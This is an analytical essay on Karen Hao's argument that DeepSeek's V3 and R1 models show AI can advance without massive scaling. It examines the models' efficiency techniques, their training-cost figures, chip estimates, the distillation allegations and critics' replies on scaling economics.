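# Karen Hao's argument that DeepSeek shows AI does not need massive scaling

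## What DeepSeek built and what its cost figures cover

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in Hangzhou in 2023, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with language models that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones and had a low reported training cost. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* appeared in May 2025, took this as evidence that AI can progress without the growing numbers of chips and data centers that American companies were buying. Critics answer that cheaper methods and greater scale work together, and that cheaper AI may increase total computing. Much of the disagreement is about what DeepSeek built and what its cost figure covers.

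### Scaling and the market fall of January 2025

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Compute is the computing work this takes and, by extension, the chips that do it. Since about 2020, AI companies have improved their models largely by scaling, which means using more compute and more data, usually with larger models.

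In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a scaling law: a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power law in training compute, L = a·C^(−α), where L is the error, C is the compute, and a and α are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by the same fraction. This let companies predict how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it, but each further improvement of the same proportion required ten times as much compute as the last. The law holds for a given method, and a better method lowers the whole curve, so that less compute reaches the same performance. DeepSeek reported this kind of efficiency gain.

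DeepSeek released its model R1 on January 20, 2025. A day later OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers. By January 27 DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store. That day shares of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell about 17 percent. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the loss in value at more than $600 billion. Investors feared that the industry had planned for far more chips than it would need. The cost figure that alarmed them was a month old and was for an earlier DeepSeek model.

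### How V3 saves compute

That earlier model is V3, which DeepSeek published in December 2024 and later built R1 on. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to sell in China under American export controls. It has the same processing power as the H100 but slower links between chips.

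V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token because of a design called mixture of experts. A conventional, "dense" model uses every parameter on every token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the block that does much of the arithmetic with 256 small networks, the experts, plus one more that handles every token. For each token, a router scores all 256 experts by how well they match the token's current representation and sends the token to only the top eight. The layer then adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Since the arithmetic depends mainly on active parameters, V3 needs about one-eighteenth as much per token as a dense model of the same total size. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could probably perform as well with fewer than 671 billion parameters.

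Mixture of experts is an old idea, and its known weakness is that if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small correction that affects only the router's choice, lowering it after each training step for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. The slow links between machines were a harder problem, because tokens have to cross them to reach their experts, and on this cluster communication would have taken about as long as calculation. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and rewrote the training schedule so that chips exchange data for one piece of work while calculating another.

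V3 also saves on inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. To produce each new token, a model uses two sets of numbers for every earlier token, the keys and the values, which it stores to avoid recalculating them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the conversation and limits how many users a chip can serve at once. V3 instead stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. With DeepSeek's published dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer (128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers), while V3 stores 576, about 98 percent fewer. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a smaller reduction of about 93 percent, which is still enough to change the price of running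 a model.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This reduces memory use and, in theory, doubles the speed of the multiplications. But 8 bits span a narrow range, so one outlier can force a whole array onto a scale too coarse for the other numbers. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, moved the running sums into 32-bit precision at short intervals, and kept sensitive components, such as the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit training.

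Patel and colleagues point out that leading American labs had used 8-bit training for some time, but they call the compressed cache a key innovation. CSIS judges that some of DeepSeek's techniques were already known inside American companies and that others were new, and it reports that American university researchers had reproduced some of the results. The efficiency gain was real, but comparisons with American models have to account for release dates. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, DeepSeek measured V3 at 88.5 percent, against 87.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o had come out seven months before V3.

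### From V3 to R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained R1 from V3's base version, the model before any training as an assistant. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

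For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each one against the known solution or ran it through tests, and gave a reward for a correct result and for the right format. The method then compares each answer with its own group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. The standard alternative trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. Using the group average instead saves the computation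 that the second model would require.

DeepSeek first did this with no worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Its answers grew much longer as it began to check and revise its steps, and longer answers take more compute at inference.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added some 200,000 samples on other tasks. They then fine-tuned again on the whole set and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME test, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science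 questions (71.5 against 75.7) and short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0).

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's cost figures are a multiplication. The company counted the hours its chips ran and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
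| V3: training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The V3 numbers are consistent with one another. At 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The R1 numbers came later, in the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. CTV News ran the headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, but that figure covers only the last step. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes clear that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base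 model. Before rounding, the two costs add up to $5.87 million.

In January 2025, before DeepSeek had published R1's compute, Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was withholding the number because it would reveal more chips than DeepSeek's account suggested. The figure DeepSeek later gave is about 5 percent of V3's. If it is accurate, at least the final runs used little compute.

DeepSeek states in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Patel and colleagues report that the compressed cache alone took a team several months, and they put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. The figure also excludes salaries and the work of gathering and cleaning the data. The R1 total leaves out trials that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using older chips. A rental price covers only the hours of the training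 run, but DeepSeek used its own cluster, which someone had to buy, house and power before the run began. Renting the same 2,048 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million for a full year, so even a few months of experiments could exceed the headline figure.

None of this makes the figure false. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher whom CSIS quotes, considers the compute of a final run very useful for judging how efficient a method is and very unhelpful for estimating what a project cost. The fair comparison is with other companies' final runs, and Hao's cost comparisons should meet the same standard. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. On that basis, DeepSeek's training was cheaper by a factor of between three or four and perhaps fifteen, which is impressive but much smaller than the gap between $6 million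 and a $500 billion building plan.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade and had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022. In the best-known estimate, Patel and colleagues say the two companies had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, by January 2025. They attribute about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s to DeepSeek, and the rest are H20s, a weaker model made for China. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them.

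These numbers are much less certain than the chip-hours. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and it describes some of the H20s as still on order. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for trading, research and serving users. The H100s are the most disputed, because China could never legally import them, so DeepSeek would have a reason to conceal any it had. CSIS finds it credible that DeepSeek trained V3 only on H800s, since so many of the model's design choices make sense only for chips with slow links, but notes that this does not show what other chips DeepSeek owned.

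If the estimate is right, V3's training run used about 4 percent of the chips available to the two firms. Even a fleet half as large would weaken the account of a small outsider beating the giants with a handful of chips. But many rebuttals compared $1.6 billion with $5.576 million, which is also misleading because the larger figure covers equipment that serves many projects over several years.

### The distillation allegation

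Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a common and legitimate technique, and DeepSeek openly used it to train smaller models on R1's outputs. The allegation is that DeepSeek also distilled American models without permission. If it did, it benefited from training its rivals paid for, and its own spending does not reflect what it would cost to reach the same level independently.

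OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) about a February 2026 memo from OpenAI to a US House committee. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American work and of disguising its methods.

DeepSeek answers in the expanded R1 paper that V3's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. Guo and colleagues concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. R1-Zero's training partly supports the denial, since the reward came from checking answers and not from imitating another model's reasoning. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a base model can already produce some of the time, and the paper also says that V3's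 training data held a large amount of worked reasoning.

The accusations since then are more specific and concern later conduct. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only a little over 150,000 of these exchanges, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the charge officially in September 2026, according to Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays reports from October that DeepSeek had trained newer models on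 the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

By late 2026, the claim that DeepSeek has distilled American models rests on detailed accusations from two companies and the US government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. For V3 and R1, the firmest evidence is still DeepSeek's admission of indirect exposure through the web, and nobody has published an estimate of how much more the two models would have cost without that exposure.

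## Hao's case against scaling

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT. According to the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, she worked as senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review and covered American and Chinese tech companies for the Wall Street Journal. She was a few months from publishing *Empire of AI*, her account of OpenAI and the industry around it, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT.

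### The argument of January 2025

On January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Hao gave her interpretation of DeepSeek in a thread on X. She expanded on it in two interviews: Hendrix's *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink* (2025), which Tech Policy Press published the next day, and the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025).

Hao starts from the claim that DeepSeek matched leading American models with about one-fiftieth of the resources. She concludes that scaling can't be the only way to improve AI, and she thinks it is far from the best. Before DeepSeek, the industry had argued that progress required the harm its data centers do through their demand for power and water and their effect on nearby towns. But if the same progress is possible without most of those data centers, she argues, the trade-off was false and the harm was avoidable.

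Hao accepts that scaling improves performance, but she objects to how completely companies came to rely on it, and why. In the thread she called the case for scaling more a business argument than a scientific one, and she told Hendrix that a "dogma" had taken hold because the method promised quick commercial returns. By her account, researchers before ChatGPT worked on many neural network designs and ways of making them efficient. Within a few years nearly everyone had settled on training a transformer (the type of network behind both ChatGPT and V3) on text from the internet and continually enlarging it.

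In chapter 4 of her book, Hao makes a related argument that neural networks beat the older approach, in which programmers wrote facts and rules into the system by hand, partly because the path to a profit was short and "well suited to corporate planning cycles." Neon Vagabond's *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts*, a hostile but attentive blog post, quotes the passage at length. The blogger answers that the older approach lost because it hardly worked for anyone, and notes that Hao's own example is IBM's Watson, on which the company spent more than $4 billion before giving up. Scaling also appeals to investors, because the scaling law makes its results predictable. Commercial interest may well explain why the industry neglected other methods, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for scaling.

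Hao argues that a Chinese company got there first mainly because of scarcity. She told Hendrix that companies with plenty of capital take the easy path, which for American companies was to buy more chips. Export controls closed that option to Chinese firms. In May 2023 she had reported on Chinese researchers who trained models on mixtures of different chips, some of them Chinese, while American companies bought a single new generation in bulk. Some of the researchers were also trying to train one model across several sites. She applied the same reasoning to Stargate, recalling that people at the startup where she once worked called an investment from SoftBank "the kiss of death" because so much money removed any need to fix a weak product.

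She also credits DeepSeek's flat organization and the growing number of Chinese researchers who stay in China, so scarcity is only part of her explanation. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that export controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. By June 2025, in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World*, Hao described those innovations more modestly, as existing techniques from the research literature that DeepSeek had combined with great engineering skill. That fits her view that American companies could have done the same but had no reason to try, and it means they can adopt the techniques now.

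Her policy proposals follow from the false trade-off. She wants Congress to ask AI companies how much they invest in efficiency. She also wants rules on the size, energy sources and water use of data centers, and a ban on companies entering towns under the names of shell companies. The industry's standard reply was that regulation would give China the lead. Hao told the Reuters Institute that this no longer held, since the United States had left its companies unregulated and a Chinese firm "still ended up doing better under a constrained environment." That overstates DeepSeek's performance, because its R1 model at best roughly equaled OpenAI's o1.

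### Scale in *Empire of AI*

Hao argues in the book that AI companies resemble colonial empires. She listed four parallels for The Intercept in January 2026. The companies take resources that are not theirs, such as copyrighted work and personal data. They pay very little to essential workers, including data labelers in Kenya and Venezuela. They employ or fund most AI researchers, and so shape what the public knows about the technology. And they claim a civilizing mission, in which a good empire has to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities) before an evil one does.

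Scale connects these parallels, because a company that trains ever larger models needs more text, more people to filter it, and more land, power and water. In Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), an interview from the month the book was published, Hao called this escalation "truly the thing that is bringing us towards catastrophe." Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, a review of the book, stresses that she treats scaling as a choice. OpenAI made it partly to pursue AGI and partly to beat competitors, and the whole industry then came to take it for granted. According to *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki, an unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary, Hao describes in chapter 18 how OpenAI's Orion model fell short of expectations in late 2024, which suggested that returns from scaling were diminishing.

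DeepSeek matters to this thesis because the civilizing mission is supposed to excuse the rest. If a company can build comparable AI with far fewer resources, the mission no longer justifies taking so many. Hao made this connection on Democracy Now! two weeks after the book came out. OpenAI says it needs hundreds of thousands of chips to train a single model, she said, and "that is what DeepSeek proved wrong."

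Hao has made two corrections to her evidence on the buildout's burden on the public, both after the blogger Andy Masley challenged her book's water figures. In November 2025 she acknowledged an apparent error in a figure comparing a proposed Google data center in Chile with the nearby town. She later told The Intercept that a unit mistake in a government document had inflated the figure a thousandfold. She also corrected her description of a study of AI's overall water impact, which she had cited as measuring water consumption (water that evaporates) when it measured water use.

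### Other ways to build AI

Hao's argument combines three claims. The weakest is that there are other ways to build useful AI. A stronger one is that a given ability can be built for far less than American companies have paid for it. The strongest is that the buildout is unnecessary. She tends to move from one to the next, but the evidence for each is quite different.

Hao's favorite example of another way to build AI is not DeepSeek but Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that she describes in the epilogue of her book. The station had archives of elders speaking te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy had nearly wiped out, and it wanted learners to be able to read along. Too few people were fluent enough to transcribe the recordings, so the station decided to build a speech-recognition model. It first asked the community whether people wanted one, then explained how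 it would use and protect the data and asked volunteers to donate recordings. The community still controls the data. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *We need to talk about the gigantism of artificial intelligence*, an account of Hao's talks in Brazil and Berlin in 2026, reports that the model reached 86 percent accuracy with 310 hours of audio.

Hao told Democracy Now! that she would like to see many more small systems of this kind, each with one task and carefully chosen data. She cited models that detect cancer in medical scans and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins. These examples show that useful AI can be small, which almost nobody disputes. But they all depend on a well-defined task and on data that somebody can collect. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. A model that transcribes Māori can't write software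 or answer a legal question, and the large companies are competing to meet demand for systems that can. In a related criticism, Dessewffy writes that alternative research plainly exists, but that Hao says little about the conditions under which it could become a real counterweight to companies that hold most of the chips and data.

Hao's two main examples support different conclusions. Te Hiku shows that some needs don't call for a general-purpose model at all, while DeepSeek shows that a general-purpose model can cost less than people thought. DeepSeek still follows the approach Hao criticizes, since V3 is a very large transformer and much of its training text came from the web. She acknowledged as much to the Reuters Institute, saying that DeepSeek was not a "gold star" for others to chase. In her view, it had eased one problem while "adopting Silicon Valley's playbook" on the others, including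 privacy, copyright and where the training data comes from.

### How much cheaper DeepSeek was

Hao has given different estimates of the gap between DeepSeek and American models. In the thread, she put it at one-fiftieth. She later compared DeepSeek's $6 million with an American state of the art of "$10 billion reaching higher than that" when speaking to Hendrix. On Democracy Now!, she spoke of "two orders of magnitude" less computing, energy and data. SemiAnalysis put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. Amodei gives the company's own figure, writing that it "cost a few $10M's to train." He gives no exact number, so the table below uses $30 million for illustration.

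| Comparison | Cost of the American model | Ratio to $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on Amodei | $30 million (illustrative) | 5 |
| Hao's thread on X | $300 million (implied) | 50 |
| Hao on Democracy Now! | $600 million (implied) | 100 |
| Hao to Hendrix | $10 billion | about 1,670 |

The $10 billion figure is the hardest to defend. Hao gave no source for it, and it was far above any training cost a company had disclosed by then. It resembles a forecast by Amodei, who said in 2024, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, that the cost of a model had reached $1 billion and might reach $10 billion in 2026. A sum that large could also be a company's total spending on chips, but then DeepSeek's figure has to include its chips too. SemiAnalysis's disputed estimate for the servers that DeepSeek shares with its parent fund is $1.6 billion, which would bring the ratio down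 to about 6.

Her claim of a hundredfold difference in training data also fails. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its rivals would have had to use about 1,500 trillion. Meta reported roughly 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024.

Even the factor of 5 partly reflects timing. Amodei describes V3 as close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and he guesses that the cost of reaching a given performance was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 2 to 3 in seven to ten months, so DeepSeek would still be ahead of the trend, but only by a factor of about 2.

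Amodei has a stake in the dispute because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. He wrote the essay to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a policy that DeepSeek's success had made look futile. He also doesn't explain what his figure includes. Hao's general reply to doubts about DeepSeek applies to him too. She told the Reuters Institute that people were "uniquely sceptical of a Chinese company," although anyone could download and test DeepSeek's models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in effect evaluating themselves.

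Hao is right about performance. Her claim about training cost is harder to check, because downloading a model reveals its size but, as Amodei points out, not how many tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek did publish figures that readers can check against one another, whereas the estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet rests on a phrase in an essay. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost about 3 to 8 times as much to train as DeepSeek's model. Hao's figure of one-fiftieth would require Sonnet to have cost $300 million, ten times the illustrative figure. She may have had a larger or older American model in mind, for which the gap would be wider.

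So the claim that a given ability can cost much less still holds, but the saving on a training run is several-fold rather than 50-fold. A several-fold saving is valuable to any company that pays for training runs, but it is much weaker evidence than a 50-fold saving that the industry had overlooked a completely different way of working.

### Unnecessary for what?

Hao told the Reuters Institute in January 2025 that the industry faced a choice of direction, and she suspected the Trump administration would push further with the existing approach. A year later she told The Intercept that the speed of construction had shocked her, partly because the infrastructure is "actually not technically necessary." She cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wanted to have 250 gigawatts of data centers by 2033, at a cost of about $10 trillion. That capacity is about 45 times New York City's average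 power use. She compared the word "AI" to "transportation," which covers both bicycles and rockets, and said the industry advertises the benefits of bicycles while building rockets.

Whether the buildout is necessary depends on its purpose. It was clearly not necessary for training another model as good as the best ones of January 2025. Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports this point better than Hao's own numbers do. At $30 million per training run, the $500 billion planned for Stargate would pay for more than 16,000 runs, and no company needs that many models like Sonnet. The companies want the chips for research, for serving users, and above all for training much better models. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and he thought DeepSeek's results didn't change that. DeepSeek had caught up with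 existing models, but that doesn't show whether better methods could have taken it past them on the same budget. The price of a training run also doesn't indicate how many chips it takes to answer hundreds of millions of people every day.

Hao's case is stronger for the purposes she cares about. Reviving a language, detecting cancer earlier or fitting more renewable power into a grid may need only modest computing, and a town asked to give up drinking water for a data center can fairly ask which of these it will get in return. She rejects AGI as a goal, arguing that scientists have no agreed definition of human intelligence and so can't tell when a machine has matched it. But a company that pays for a general-purpose system to write its software doesn't need that definition if the system works. When Hao calls the buildout technically unnecessary, she is also judging which uses of AI are worth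 having, which is a reasonable subject for public debate but not one that DeepSeek's accounts can settle.

The remedies Hao proposed in 2026 leave some room for large models. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, she wants open-source models, large language models that consume fewer resources, and much more money for specialized systems. She still cites DeepSeek as proof that better network designs and data can replace some of the computing.

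She also saw early on that cheaper AI might make things worse. In the Reuters Institute interview, she expected DeepSeek to draw more companies into the market and warned that they would multiply the burden if many of them took the resource-intensive route. She hoped they would choose cheaper methods instead, but a company that learns to train a model for a fifth of the price can spend the savings on a bigger one.

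## Whether efficiency can replace scale

Within days of Hao's thread, critics argued that DeepSeek's efficiency did not remove the need for scale. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, replied that V3 had one of the largest parameter counts of any language model and a huge training set, so DeepSeek had "just scaled more efficiently." Jon Stokes, a technology writer and co-founder of Ars Technica, described R1 as a new type of scaling that also needs a lot of chips. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called efficiency and scaling complementary. He argued that better algorithms get more performance from a given amount of compute, and that adding compute then improves performance further. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, thought DeepSeek's techniques with ten times the compute would produce a much better model.

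Goldberg is right about parameters and data, but V3 took little compute for its size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters and a similar amount of training text, needed about eleven times as many. The ratio is the same in chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that V3 took 2.8 million, while Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips and performed comparably or worse. This gap is larger than the one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and helps Hao's case, although Llama 3.1 came out five months before V3 and Meta had chosen a compute-heavy design. Brown and Todd were predicting what more compute would add, which can be tested with DeepSeek's later models but not with V3 alone.

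### Amodei's account of efficiency gains

Amodei makes the same argument as Brown in more detail, with invented numbers. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds 20 points:

share solved = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(budget in millions of dollars)

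Now suppose researchers find a method that needs a tenth of the compute. Amodei says gains that large turn up every once in a while, and that companies regularly find smaller ones of 1.2 or 2 times. After a tenfold gain, every dollar does the work of ten:

| Training budget | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 40% |
| $10 million | 40% | 60% |
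| $100 million | 60% | 80% |

A company content with 40 percent can now pay $1 million instead of $10 million, which is the saving Hao has in mind. But a company that keeps spending $100 million goes from 60 to 80 percent, which would have cost $1 billion with the old method. If both adopt the new method, a company with $100 million also stays 20 points ahead of one with $10 million.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which option companies will take. Amodei expects them to keep spending because a more capable model is worth much more to them. Hao could accept every number in the table and still say that 40 percent is enough for most of what people need.

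Amodei also argues that V3 was no great surprise, calling it "on-trend at best." He estimates that training costs fall fourfold each year, so by the end of 2024 he would have expected a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o to cost three to four times less to train than they did. He considers V3 weaker than those two by the equivalent of another factor of two in compute, so even a training cost eight times lower than theirs would only have kept up with the trend.

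Amodei's conclusion depends on that second factor. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an illustrative figure, V3 was about five times cheaper. That is a smaller reduction than an eightfold trend predicts, but a larger one than a three- or fourfold trend predicts. Amodei supports the factor of two by citing Sonnet's lead in real-world coding and various evaluations, but he gives no figures, and V3 slightly outscored Sonnet on MMLU. Either way, V3 was within a factor of two of the trend, so it was an efficient model that roughly continued earlier progress.

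### Small models that beat larger ones

Amodei's numbers make scaling look very rewarding, but the measured returns look poorer. Kaplan and colleagues found a scaling exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers a model's prediction error by only about 11 percent. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* agrees that scaling has clearly worked but questions how impressive the gains are, given the compute they took. How impressive they are depends on what a model with 11 percent less error can do, which the scaling law doesn't predict.

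Sara Hooker, a former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, makes the best technical case for Hao's side in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Her main evidence, as Dubach explains in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before DeepSeek became famous.

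But counting parameters exaggerates the saving in compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the six-operations rule, Llama needed about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but took only about five times less compute, because Meta had scaled up the data instead. A fivefold saving in the seven months between the two releases is still faster than Amodei's trend. But on the day it released the small Llama, Meta also released a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which clearly outperformed the small one. Hooker compares models of different generations, which shows how quickly methods improve but not that size stops helping once the method is fixed.

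Research on the period before DeepSeek found that both better algorithms and more compute improved language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analyzed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90 percent interval was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of between 64 and 1.5. The paper also concluded that growth in compute contributed even more to the improvement than better algorithms did.

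### Falling costs and Chinese models in American companies

The cost of using a model of a given quality has fallen even faster. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

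Prices in September 2026 varied just as widely between companies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists what developers pay per million tokens of output. DeepSeek charged $1.20 for V4.1-Flash at peak hours and half that at other times, while OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic $25 for Claude Opus 5. The gap was even wider for text that a model had already processed and stored, which matters for AI agents that reread the same files. Reading a 500,000-token file one hundred times would cost 15 cents with DeepSeek off-peak, $20 with OpenAI and $25 with Anthropic. Prices include a profit margin, so they are a weaker measure of compute than they seem. American companies also sell cheap models. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens, the same as V4.1-Flash at peak hours.

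Many American customers have decided that cheap models are good enough. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and effective, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that Chinese models are also among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, but that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter.

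These companies had access to the leading American models and chose something cheaper for at least part of their work. That is stronger evidence for Hao's argument than any benchmark, and it suggests a better version of the argument than the one she made in January 2025. With prices falling 13-fold each year, a customer who waits about 11 months can get the same ability for a tenth of the price. Much of the money in the largest budgets therefore goes toward having that ability earlier, and a town next to a new data center could reasonably ask whether getting a better model a year sooner is worth the burden.

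But someone has to reach a new level of ability before others can make it cheap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, responded to the excitement about R1 by saying that a company that can serve a model at lower cost can't necessarily produce a better one. If companies with little compute could also reach new levels first, his distinction would matter much less.

### Scarcity and innovation

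Hao thinks scarcity makes it possible for efficiency to replace scale. Two days after her thread, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) gave the same explanation ("Scarcity fosters innovation") and concluded that export controls might be speeding up Chinese AI.

Amodei disputes the premise, arguing that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than the major American companies. He takes the reported 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what those companies had. The chip count is SemiAnalysis's disputed estimate, and a shortage by a factor of two or three could still change what engineers work on. DeepSeek's chief executive did feel short of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments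 of advanced chips are the problem." His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity helped him.

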